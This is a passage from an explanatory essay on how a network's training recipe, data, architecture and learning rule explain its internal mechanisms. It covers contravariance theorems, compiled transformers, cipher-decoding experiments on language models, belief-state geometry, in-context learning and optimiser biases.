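Cao and Yamins draw their evidence from vision. Networks trained only to categorise photographs predicted the activity of cells in several visual areas of monkeys' brains, after researchers had fitted a linear formula to connect the two. Untrained networks predicted this activity less well, as did layers matched to the wrong brain area. Cao and Yamins argue that this success would be close to a miracle if the task and the general architecture did not constrain both the networks and the brains.

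The inference from a result back to the recipe that produced it is weaker. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper about altered states of consciousness, cites a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. The networks may all have converged on one solution, or the comparison may have been too loose to tell several solutions apart. In either case, we can't tell from a good match with the brain which recipe produced the brain.

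Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove versions of the further claim for idealised networks. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear formula converts the sums entering the units of one network into those of the other. The layers are strongly aligned if single units match one to one, apart from a change of scale. Their first theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned at two successive layers. Between those layers, each unit turns negative sums into zero, which puts a bend in its response where the sum crosses zero. A linear formula cannot erase a bend, so the bends in one network must coincide with the bends in the other, and the units that produce them must match:

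share of units that match ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of units a network of that architecture needs to reach a given loss. If a task needs at least 600 units in a layer of 1,000, at least 60 per cent of them will match. The number m also measures how hard the task is, and unlike the subset definition, it lets us compare two tasks when neither includes the other.

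A second theorem requires weak alignment between two networks only at the final layer. If neither network has redundant units, their single units then match at the earlier layers as well. Exceptions are possible, but weights drawn at random have zero probability of being among them. For transformers, the results cover the attention heads and the perceptrons but not the individual numbers in the residual stream.

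These results support the claim less than they might seem to. The second theorem requires matching outputs, which is a stronger condition than equal scores because two networks that are each right 80 per cent of the time can fail on different examples. Another version of the theorem allows approximate matches, but it multiplies the squared error at the output by a squared constant for every layer. If the constant were 2, ten layers would multiply the squared error by about a million, which could make the guarantee worthless. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the constants for real architectures. They also leave open whether trained networks and brains are free of redundant units, and whether gradient descent, which does not draw weights at random, tends to lead to the exceptions.

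Experiments could refute the claim that real networks and real tasks behave this way, though not the tautology or the theorem. Researchers could train many networks on easier and harder versions of a task and measure how similar the networks' internal activity is. It would count against the claim if similarity did not rise with difficulty, or if two networks without redundant units gave the same outputs on a hard task by plainly different means. Yamins and Nayebi cite one favourable result, in which harder tasks made the activity of recurrent networks more similar across random seeds while their weights became more different. They also suggest removing units, or retraining with narrower layers, to find out how many units a task needs. If a task needed only 5 per cent of the units, their first theorem would guarantee only a 5 per cent match.

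A fair test has to fix in advance what counts as similar. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), the standard that Cao and Yamins use for mapping a model onto a brain allows for abstraction and does not require identical internal structures. This is reasonable, but a defender who could choose the level of abstraction after seeing the results could never be proved wrong. Observing that nature contains only one solution is not enough either, because, as Cao and Yamins note, other solutions may have been possible but never evolved.

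Even if the claim is true, a scientist who finds a mechanism in one network can only expect to find much the same mechanism in another. The scientist would still have to study a network to identify the mechanism, because the claim does not show how to derive it from the task.

### Compiled, twin and untrained networks

In 2023 researchers at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Programmers write in a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and perceptrons can do, such as selecting earlier tokens and combining their values. For example, they can write a program that sorts a list and run the compiled transformer without any training. This is the direct construction that Lillicrap and Kording wished for, but it works only for tasks that people already know how to program.

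A compiled transformer has a circuit explanation from the start, because the programmer chose the algorithm. It has no recipe explanation, because it was not trained. Marr's question of why the network computes what it does still has an answer. If the network sorts lists, for example, it does so because sorting suits the programmer's purpose. The network also has a history, which consists of the programmer's decisions.

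If a training run happened to arrive at exactly the same weights as a compiled network, the two networks would behave identically and have the same circuit explanation, and nobody could tell them apart by examining them. So even someone who understood a circuit completely could not tell from it why the circuit is there. Compiled networks also bear on the contravariance principle. A programmer asked for clock arithmetic would probably write something closer to adding and carrying than to the trained transformer's use of waves. If both methods can run on a transformer, this task has at least two very different solutions, as the principle would lead us to expect for an easy task.

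A training recipe describes a type of history, so it can explain what two networks trained with the same recipe and data but different random seeds have in common, such as the presence of copying heads. But suppose the heads that copy "Quarrendon" are in layers 4 and 5 of one network and layers 5 and 7 of the other. The seed must ultimately be responsible, since nothing else about their training differed, but knowing that one seed was 42 and the other 43 explains little. A useful explanation would have to follow the two runs and find where they diverged.

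The shared recipe therefore explains more of a network at some levels of description than at others. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which circuits' algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carried them out changed. They recommend treating the choice of level as a hypothesis to test. If that pattern also holds for networks that differ only in their random seed, the recipe explains the algorithm, and the individual run explains which heads carry it out.

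An untrained network computes a function with its architecture and random weights, but that function was not selected for any task, so neither a normative explanation nor Marr's "why" applies. Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks with good architectures still often predict brain activity well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. Anything a network can do before its first training step is due to its architecture and starting weights, so the objective does not explain it.

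## What the objective and the training data explain

During pre-training, gradient descent lowers the next-token loss, which is an average over the training text:

L = −E[log p(next token | context)]

Here log is the natural logarithm, and E means the average over all contexts and the tokens that follow them. The formula depends on the model only through p and on the data only through E, so we can work out what the objective and the data would determine if training succeeded completely.

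### The lowest loss a model can reach

No model can reduce this loss to zero on ordinary text, because the text is partly unpredictable. Suppose "tea" follows "a cup of" 75 per cent of the time and "coffee" follows it otherwise. Given only those three words, a model can do no better than assign "tea" a probability of 0.75.

Write q for the true probability of a token in its context. Since −log p = −log q + log(q/p), averaging both sides splits the loss in two:

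L = −E[log q] + E[log(q/p)]

The term −E[log q] is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. It does not contain p, so training cannot change it. The term E[log(q/p)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It cannot be negative. The logarithm of x is never greater than x − 1, so the average of log(p/q) is at most the average of p/q − 1, which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only if p equals q in every context that occurs. For the cup of tea:

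| Model's probability for "tea" | Loss | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |

OPEN-1B's loss of 2.58 nats per token is also a sum of entropy and divergence, but nobody knows how much each contributes, because nobody knows the true probabilities for web text.

If a model reached the minimum loss, the objective and the data together would determine its output in every context in the training distribution. They would not determine its internals, since many different sets of weights can compute the same outputs. They also would not determine its behaviour in other contexts, since those contexts don't contribute to the average loss and the model could output anything there without changing it.

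Rare contexts have very little weight in the loss. If a model's divergence is 5 nats in a context that makes up one position in a billion, correcting the error completely would lower the loss by 0.000000005 nats. A perfect model would not have this error, but a real training run may end long before gradient descent corrects it.

The formula is also an idealisation, because it averages over the distribution the text came from, while the training program averages over a particular body of text. Most long contexts occur only once in that text, with one next token, so a model that reproduced the text word for word would have the lowest possible loss on it. OPEN-1B lacks the capacity to do this, because even its compressed training text is more than 200 times larger than what it could memorise. It has to rely on regularities in the text instead, and the loss formula alone does not determine which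 ones it will learn or how it will extend them to new text.

### Whether data belong on the list

The same formula applies to French novels, DNA sequences and coin flips. A transformer that reached the minimum loss on coin flips would give each outcome a probability of 0.5 whatever came before, and attention heads that copy earlier tokens would be useless to it. So the next-token objective alone does not explain anything specific that a model does. Even the copying of "Quarrendon" depends on repetition in the training texts.

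Richards and colleagues nevertheless left data out of their three components, and there is a case for doing so. One can write the formula for the loss without choosing any data, and leaving the data out keeps the recipe compact. For a brain, the data are whatever the animal encounters, which is arguably a fact about the world rather than the brain.

Simon and colleagues count data as a component. They define the task as an objective that measures the network's performance on a dataset, so the objective can't be computed without the data. They also concede that data distributions "have defied simple characterization", even though researchers can inspect every example.

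A third list leaves out the learning rule. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem that a language model has to solve by its training task, training distribution and architecture. These correspond to the goal, environment and computational limits that the psychologist John Anderson used to describe the problem facing any cognitive system.

Part of the disagreement is about words, because "objective" can mean either the formula or the formula applied to particular data. Anyone who defends the shorter list has to choose between these meanings. The formula is compact but explains very little until the data is added, and the two together explain a great deal but take up hundreds of gigabytes. The most useful explanations may combine the formula with a few statistics of the data. Researchers have tried this in at least three ways, which differ in how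 much they worked out before looking at a trained network.

### Improbable right answers

McCoy and colleagues use an approach familiar from biology. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on hidden food. A biologist could have predicted this from the problem each bird has to solve. McCoy and colleagues similarly asked what to expect of a system whose problem is to predict the next word of internet text. They predicted that it would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text. They also expected improbable inputs to lower its performance, but to a smaller degree.

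Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding is mechanical, and each message has exactly one right answer, so it ought to make no difference whether the answer is a likely sentence. The reason to expect a difference comes from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

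One of their test messages decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?". Suppose that a model's imperfect reading of the cipher favours "owl" over "own" by 50 to 1, while ordinary English favours "own" in that position by 1,000 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 20 to 1 in favour of "own". GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, answered "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a language model's behaviour should look as if it calculated these two factors separately, not that it actually does so.

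If the model decoded the cipher perfectly, P(input | output) would be zero for "own", and how common the word is could not matter. A model at the minimum of the loss would therefore show no such effect on the kinds of message its training text contains. The prediction also assumes that real models fall short of the minimum. The loss formula makes this plausible for ciphers, because enciphered text is so rare that mistakes on it add almost nothing to the loss.

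To vary the probability of the answer, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from an online news service. They made less probable versions by having another language model swap in unlikely words of the same length, and still less probable ones by shuffling the words. They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4's accuracy on some of them was:

| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
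|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% (probable answer) | 13% (improbable answer) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (probable answer) | 53% (improbable answer) |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% (probable answer) | 2% (improbable answer) |
| Multiply by a fraction and add a number | 33% (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 0% (similar but rare formula) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |
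| Sort numbers | 82% (ascending) | 80% (descending) |

The two sorting tasks make a good control, because if reverse order were simply harder, sorting numbers in descending order should be harder too. In C4, a large public collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, mentions of descending order are only about 1.5 times as common as mentions of ascending order.

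GPT-4 also did better on common ciphers than on rare ones. Of the 25 possible shifts, 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in C4. People use a shift of 1 to illustrate the cipher, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages correctly for each of these shifts and fewer than 3 per cent for every other shift. It decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but 2 per cent with a shift of 2. Nothing in the loss formula distinguishes 2 from 3, so this difference must come from the data.

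McCoy and colleagues derived the direction of these effects, but not their sizes, from the problem the models were trained to solve. Afterwards, they fitted a logistic regression to the results to estimate the relation between accuracy and the probability of the answer. They could not observe GPT-4's training text or the probability of a sentence, so they used C4 in place of the first and the older model GPT-2 to estimate the second. One result does not fit their account, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in C4. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents, which is possible, but they had no way to check.

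The probability of the answer can explain some of the errors but not others. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 answered one message with the start of Hamlet's soliloquy, as one would expect if it had failed to decode the input and produced famous text instead. But with a shift of 2, it turned "This decision" into "This decryption", which is a less probable phrase in general. The instructions were about ciphers, and their vocabulary seems to have influenced the answer.

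#### Reasoning models and later tests

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was a harder test because its developers had also trained it, with reinforcement learning, to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it several of the same tasks. It did much better than GPT-4 on the cipher, but its accuracy still fell from 92 per cent for the most probable answers to 47 per cent for the least probable.

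The effect of task rarity had nearly disappeared, perhaps because o1 scored almost perfectly on both the common and rare versions. McCoy and colleagues then made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the correct answer was an improbable message, it decoded ciphers with a shift of 13 more accurately than those with a shift of 12. It also used far more hidden reasoning tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although its accuracy was nearly the same (99.9 and 100 per cent, respectively).

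McCoy and colleagues consider all this consistent with their approach, since training for reasoning should help with such tasks and training on next-word prediction should still affect the model. But almost any mixture of improvement and remaining bias would have been consistent with it. A more precise prediction would require specifying how much each stage of training contributes. Pre-training seems to have a lasting effect on such models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in language models trained on chess, pre-training loss was a good predictor of performance after reinforcement learning.

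Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, with both English and made-up words. When they let it write out its reasoning, it decoded these shares of the messages correctly:

| Words in the message | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Made-up | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how common words look with a shift of 3, which would explain why the advantage of that shift disappears for made-up words. Memorisation explains less well why English words have a large advantage at shifts of 6 and 9, because those shifts are rare online, so the model's tendency to give probable answers probably matters too. However, there were only 25 messages of each kind, so the differences between 28, 40 and 32 per cent amount to three messages at most.

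GPT-4o could write out a cipher's letter substitutions correctly and still fail to apply them. When Musawi and Lu asked it for a table of substitutions first, nearly every table was correct, but its accuracy with a shift of 6 was only 10 per cent for English and zero for made-up words, averaged over encoding and decoding. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested later models, including some trained to reason, and found that better instructions helped most with the uncommon shifts.

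GPT-4o is two years old, and its scores don't show what current models can do. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 counted lists more accurately when the right total was a common number. For example, it counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29. More recently, Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5, to count identical items. Every model with a measurable limit lost count abruptly, at a median of 50 items and at no more than 627. Beyond that point, many wrong answers were the same round numbers whatever the true total, as expected if models are biased towards common answers.

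Other errors in the same experiment had a different pattern. Of the 47 errors Gemini 3.7 Flash made past its limit, for example, 32 were exactly 100 short. The number 223 is no more common in text than 323, so the probability of the answer cannot explain why a model would give 223 instead of 323. Dai and Fan were not testing McCoy and colleagues' theory and did not measure how common the numbers were, so even the round answers are only suggestive evidence for it.

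A better test would measure a model's own bias instead of estimating it from other models and public text. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to do this with the same cipher. The researchers give a model random letters and ask which shift produced them. Random letters provide no evidence for any shift, so any consistent preference for certain shifts must come from the model.

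### The geometry of an ideal predictor

The predictions about ciphers concern behaviour. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used the objective and the data to predict something about a network's internals, although minimising the loss does not determine those internals. They generated the training data with hidden Markov models, which are simple machines with a few internal states. At each step, the machine emits a token and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

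One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who joins partway through doesn't know where in the cycle the machine is. The best they can do is keep a probability for each state, and researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state. After each token, Bayes' rule updates it:

new belief in state j = Σ<sub>i</sub> [old belief in state i × P(token and move to j | i)] / P(token)

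Starting with no information, the tokens 1, 0 and 0 have the following effect:

| Tokens so far | About to emit 0 | About to emit 1 | About to emit a random digit | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An observer with no information and an observer who has seen 1, 0 should both give the next token an even chance of being 1, but their belief states differ. If the next token is 0, the observer who had seen 1, 0 can be certain that a 1 will follow, while the observer who started with no information can give it a probability of only 2/3. Discarding this distinction would not affect the loss on the next token, but it would raise the loss on the token after that.

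The objective therefore constrains a network's internals more than it first appears to. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a single internal state from each step to the next. An earlier theorem implies that, to reach the minimum loss, this state must contain everything in the past that is relevant to any part of the future. The theorem does not apply directly to a transformer, which can look back at earlier positions. Shai and colleagues therefore hypothesized that a transformer's activations at each position, taken across all the layers, contain the belief state.

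A belief state of a three-state machine is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For a machine called Mess3, these points form an intricate fractal that is unlikely to be found by chance. Shai and colleagues calculated this fractal from the machine alone, then trained a transformer on Mess3's output. Using linear regression, they found the same pattern in the last layer's residual stream, which had 64 numbers per position.

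Regression can find patterns that are not there, so they ran several checks. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. It was still clear when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the inputs and applied it to the other 80. When they paired the activations with the wrong belief states, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. They also knew the exact entropy of their data, so they could compare the network's loss with the theoretical minimum. The pattern became more accurate as the loss approached that minimum.

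For Mess3, next-token probabilities form much the same pattern as belief states, so the transformer might represent only those probabilities. Another experiment therefore used a machine that emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two are equal. This machine has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between belief states accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the corresponding distances within the network, compared with 31 per cent for distances between next-token predictions.

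Here it is unusually clear what was predicted and what was fitted. The theory predicted the shape before training began, and the regression then located it in the activations by fitting 195 numbers for Mess3 (three weights for each of the 64 activations, plus three constants). Some findings came from neither the theory nor the regression. For the machine with 36 belief states, Shai and colleagues found the whole pattern only after joining the activations of all the layers, because no single layer contained it. The theory had allowed for the pattern to be missing from the last layer, where distinctions that don't affect the next token are no longer useful, but it had not predicted how the pattern would be spread across the layers.

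The theory also did not predict that a linear formula would be enough to recover the belief states. A hand-built transformer solves the 36-state task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. It has the same loss as an ideal trained network, so the linear format must come from something other than the objective and the data. Shai and colleagues attribute it to the kind of solution gradient descent tends to find.

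#### How attention distorts the pattern

The exact update runs in sequence, with each belief state depending on the one before. An attention head combines information from many earlier positions at once, so a single layer cannot simply carry out the exact update token by token. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) changed the equations for optimal prediction to allow for this restriction, which gave them a partial version of Bayesian updating that a transformer can run in parallel. From the changed equations they derived the geometry of the representations, the positions the heads attend to, the vectors the heads write into the residual stream, and the token embeddings.

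This is far more detail than the objective and data alone could supply, and much of it comes from the added assumption about attention. Piotrowski and colleagues also drew on the study of trained networks, so their equations are less clearly an advance prediction than Shai and colleagues' fractal. Still, the equations show how one can start from the ideal predictor and use the architecture to explain departures from it.

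#### From toy machines to language

Shai and colleagues' machines had three to five states and two or three tokens. English has no known list of states, and the number needed would far exceed the dimensions of any residual stream, so a language model could at best hold a compressed version of the belief state. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) raises the related objection that transformers may not track the hidden state of a real language even if they do so for a toy one. It proposes generating natural-looking text influenced by a hidden variable that the researchers control, then looking for the belief state in a model given the text.

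*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) provides some evidence from full-size language models. The researchers prompted the models with the output of hidden Markov models. They could read the belief state linearly from the residual streams, and changing it changed the models' predictions. But the next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so these interventions may have worked only because they altered the part that determines those probabilities. The researchers also chose hidden Markov models whose output was fairly predictable. Being able to read a state from a network is weak evidence in any case. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites a warning that models can pass the standard tests for a world model and still represent an incoherent one.

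### Text that comes in bursts

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up something new from its input and use it immediately, without changing its weights. Copying "Quarrendon" is a simple instance. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked which features of the training data produce this ability. They suspected two well-known features of language. Words are bursty, meaning they occur in clusters, as a surname does in the one news story about its owner. Vocabulary also has a long tail, meaning a few words are very common and most are rare.

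They tested this on images of handwritten characters, where they could control both features. The collection had 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the transformer had to predict. In bursty sequences, the ninth character appeared three times among the first eight. Another character also appeared three times, so that the transformer could not succeed by repeating the most common label. In the other sequences, the researchers chose the characters at random.

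Every character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore solve a bursty sequence either by finding the same character earlier in the sequence and copying its label, or by remembering the label from previous sequences. Both methods give the same answer, and so the same loss, on those sequences. To tell them apart, Chan and colleagues tested the network on two characters it had never seen, with labels newly assigned for each sequence. Only copying works there, and guessing is right half the time. They also tested it on familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence, where only memory works.

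Training data that was burstier or had more characters led to more copying and less use of memory. With 90 per cent of the sequences bursty, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 made each one rarer and improved in-context learning. Rotating and flipping the images to reach 12,800 characters improved in-context learning further. Copying also increased when a character could have different labels in different sequences.

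In most of these experiments the networks learned to copy or to remember, but not both, whereas language models do both. Chan and colleagues reasoned that a skewed distribution might combine the two, since a network could memorise the common characters and would have to rely on copying for the rest. They made the probability of each character depend on its rank:

p(character) ∝ 1 / rank<sup>α</sup>

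When α is 0, all characters are equally common, and the networks copied but did not memorise. When α is 1, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common, and the networks did both well, although they never memorised the rare characters. With large values of α, they memorised the ten most common characters and stopped copying.

Words in natural languages also follow this formula with α close to 1. Chan and colleagues found their value by trying several, not by predicting it, and they call the match a coincidence that might not hold under other training conditions. They had proposed beforehand that burstiness and a large number of rare characters would encourage copying, and that skewed data might allow both abilities. They also expected variation in how people draw a character to make learning from context harder, but it increased copying, apparently because it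 interfered with memory even more.

The loss formula would not have led to the same predictions. Each character's label is fixed, so a network that had memorised all of them could bring the loss on the training sequences close to zero. A network that only copies gets the bursty sequences right but most of the others wrong, so its accuracy would be about 90 per cent when 90 per cent of the sequences are bursty. Minimising the loss therefore requires memorising the labels but does not require copying. The networks copied because they learned to copy sooner than they learned the labels, and some of them stopped copying as training went on. The data here explain the path of training more than its end point.

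#### The circuit that copies

Chan and colleagues measured behaviour and did not look for a circuit, but the pair of attention heads that Olsson and colleagues described could do this kind of task. At "Quarrendon", the query of the first head, called a previous-token head, matches the key of the previous position, so the head fetches the value there and adds a record of "Ilse" to the residual stream.

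The second is the induction head. At the next "Ilse", its query matches keys that contain this record, so it attends to "Quarrendon" and retrieves the value that raises that name's score. In Chan and colleagues' sequences, labels would take the place of surnames. A first head would attach each image to the label after it, and a second would find the earlier image that matches the last one and copy its label.

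The circuit implies that previous-token heads should start to develop before induction heads, because an induction head has nothing useful to match until a previous-token head has begun to record the preceding token at each position. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) looked for this order in Pythia-6.9B, a language model whose developers released 154 snapshots from its training. The researchers trained a crosscoder on middle-layer activations from 32 of these snapshots. A crosscoder is a separate network that breaks activations into a shared set of features and measures how strongly each feature is present in each snapshot.

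Ge and colleagues then used simple rules to pick out two groups of features. The 230 previous-token features, whose response to a token depends on the one just before it, appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. The 827 induction features, which respond to the second "Ilse" and help predict "Quarrendon", appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The circuit requires this order. Ge and colleagues observed the timing in the snapshots after fitting the crosscoder, rather than deriving it. Because features are not the same as heads, the result shows when the signals appeared, but not when the components that produce them did.

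Data with the right statistics do not produce copying in every network. Chan and colleagues repeated their experiment with two kinds of recurrent network that matched the transformer in depth, layer size and number of parameters. They trained these networks on the same sequences with the same loss and searched widely for settings that might work. The recurrent networks never did better than chance on new characters.

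## What architecture and learning rule explain

When two weights only had to add up to 1.5, their starting values determined where they ended. If a network multiplies its two weights together instead of adding them, the learning rule matters too. For an input x, the output of such a network is

y = w<sub>2</sub> × w<sub>1</sub> × x

Suppose the correct output is always 2x. Every pair of weights whose product is 2 then has zero loss, including 1 and 2, 4 and 0.5, and −1 and −2. The objective does not favour any of these pairs over the others.

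Gradient descent does. For the input 1, the squared-error loss is e², where e = w<sub>1</sub>w<sub>2</sub> − 2 is the error. The slope of the loss is 2e × w<sub>2</sub> for the first weight and 2e × w<sub>1</sub> for the second. After a step of size s, a little algebra gives

new (w<sub>1</sub>² − w<sub>2</sub>²) = old (w<sub>1</sub>² − w<sub>2</sub>²) × (1 − 4s²e²)

If the steps are tiny, the last factor is so close to 1 that w<sub>1</sub>² − w<sub>2</sub>² hardly changes throughout training. A network that starts near (2, 0) keeps this difference near 4. The only pair of positive weights with a product of 2 and a difference of squares of 4 is about (2.20, 0.91).

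A rule that uses only the sign of each slope keeps w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub> constant instead. Both slopes are negative on the way to the solution, so the rule adds the same small amount to both weights at every step.

| Start | Learning rule | End | Output for the input 1 if w<sub>2</sub> then grows by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| near (2, 0) | gradient descent, tiny steps | (2.20, 0.91) | 2.22 |
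| near (2, 0) | sign of the gradient, tiny steps | (2.73, 0.73) | 2.27 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | gradient descent, tiny steps | (1.41, 1.41) | 2.14 |
| near (2, 0) | gradient descent, step size 0.2 | (1.57, 1.27) | 2.16 |

All four networks compute the same function, so testing their outputs cannot tell them apart. But they have different activations between the two weights and respond differently to the same change in w<sub>2</sub>.

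Simon and colleagues describe a general version of this result. In networks of any depth that only multiply and add, gradient descent with tiny steps conserves a matrix version of w<sub>1</sub>² − w<sub>2</sub>² for every pair of successive layers. This conservation comes from a symmetry, since multiplying one weight by some number and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. Transformers also have symmetries, including one between the weights that produce an attention head's queries and those that produce its keys, which has its own conserved quantity. Ordinary training breaks these conservation laws slightly because its steps are not tiny and its batches are random.

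In the last row of the table, the step size is larger, at 0.2, and the first step alone shrinks w<sub>1</sub>² − w<sub>2</sub>² to 36 per cent of its starting value. Gradient descent also cannot settle where the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes, is above 2 divided by the step size, which is 10 here. The curvature at (2.20, 0.91) is about 11.3, so training ends at a flatter point. Simon and colleagues report that larger steps and smaller batches also favour regions of low curvature in real networks.

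### Learning rules that lead to different solutions

An optimiser is the program that carries out a learning rule, and engineers usually choose one for its speed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice also affects which solution the network reaches. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and optimisers that take different paths can end in different ones. If the loss were shaped like a single bowl, every sensible optimiser would end at the bottom, and only the speed would differ.

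They therefore distinguish the functions an architecture can express from those training can reach. A recurrent network, for instance, can in principle carry out any computation. But the gradient tends to fade or explode over long sequences, so gradient descent may never find the weights for some of those computations. On this view, the learning rule has an inductive bias, a tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

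To illustrate the argument, Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on images of handwritten digits. Each network learned three versions of the task one after another, with the pixels scrambled differently in each. The researchers compared three optimisers:

- *SGD* is plain gradient descent on random batches.
- *AdamW* scales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradients.
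- *Shampoo* also takes into account how changing one weight affects the gradients of others.

In each of ten trials, all three optimisers started from the same weights. At the end, the networks trained with Shampoo did best on the three versions because they had forgotten less of the earlier ones. Their hidden activity also occupied fewer dimensions. In another experiment, networks learned the digits two at a time. The network trained with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, ended up accurate on only the last pair, and a smaller step size did not help. The network trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Pascanu and colleagues describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution to method, and networks this small cannot show how large the effect would be in a language model.

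#### Comparing the optimiser with chance

Changing the random seed also changes the result of training, so an optimiser's effect means little until it is compared with that variation. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for networks that forecast how much American share prices will fluctuate the next day. They trained four architectures with three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer one that treats each weight matrix as a whole). In the most controlled comparison, they gave the optimisers the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order.

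In eleven of the twelve comparisons, predictions from networks trained with different optimisers differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as predictions from repeated runs of either optimiser. Changing the optimiser shifted the predictions by 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error, but changed the size of the errors by less than 0.7 per cent. Some networks also relied on different parts of the past depending on the optimiser. A recurrent network trained with Adam relied mostly on recent days, whereas the same design trained with Muon relied more on a band of days further back.

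Such differences are easier to find with share prices, which are so noisy that many functions forecast them about equally well. Simple linear formulas did as well as the networks. Changing the optimiser made more difference than repeating the training with the same one in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but not for the transformer trained with Adam or Muon. This experiment is not good evidence that the optimiser matters greatly in language models.

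#### Which settings of the rule matter

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, separated settings that change how far training has got from settings that change how it gets there. They used a family of rules that includes Adam:

change in a weight = −step size × m / v<sup>p</sup>

Here m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and p is a number the engineer chooses. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to v to avoid division by zero.) The rule is close to ordinary gradient descent when p = 0 and close to Adam when p = 0.5. If the gradient stays at some value g, then m is g and v is g², so with p = 0.5 the fraction is g divided by its absolute value, which is the sign of g. Adam with steady gradients therefore behaves like the sign rule in the table above.

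When the researchers compared runs at the same training loss, most of the effect of the step size disappeared, but the effect of p remained. On a collection of small photographs, a higher p lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones. The finding about step size seems to conflict with the curvature results that Simon and colleagues describe, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how updates were divided among the weights and how losses were divided among the examples, and a change in curvature need not show up in either.

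#### When the optimiser and the architecture are interchangeable

Pascanu and colleagues discuss a method that makes trained networks sparse, meaning that most of their weights are close to zero. In a simple version of it, each positive weight w is the square of an adjustable number u. By the chain rule, the slope for u is 2u times the slope for w, and a small change in u changes w by 2u times as much. The two factors multiply to 4u², or 4w:

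change in w = −4w × step size × slope for w

A weight of 0.01 thus moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same slope, so small weights tend to stay small. With small steps, an engineer could get the same training without changing the architecture, by changing the learning rule to multiply each step by 4w. Pascanu and colleagues accept this equivalence as an objection to their emphasis on optimisers. It also means that there is not always a single answer to how much the architecture explains, as opposed to the learning rule.

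### The same picture from two different networks

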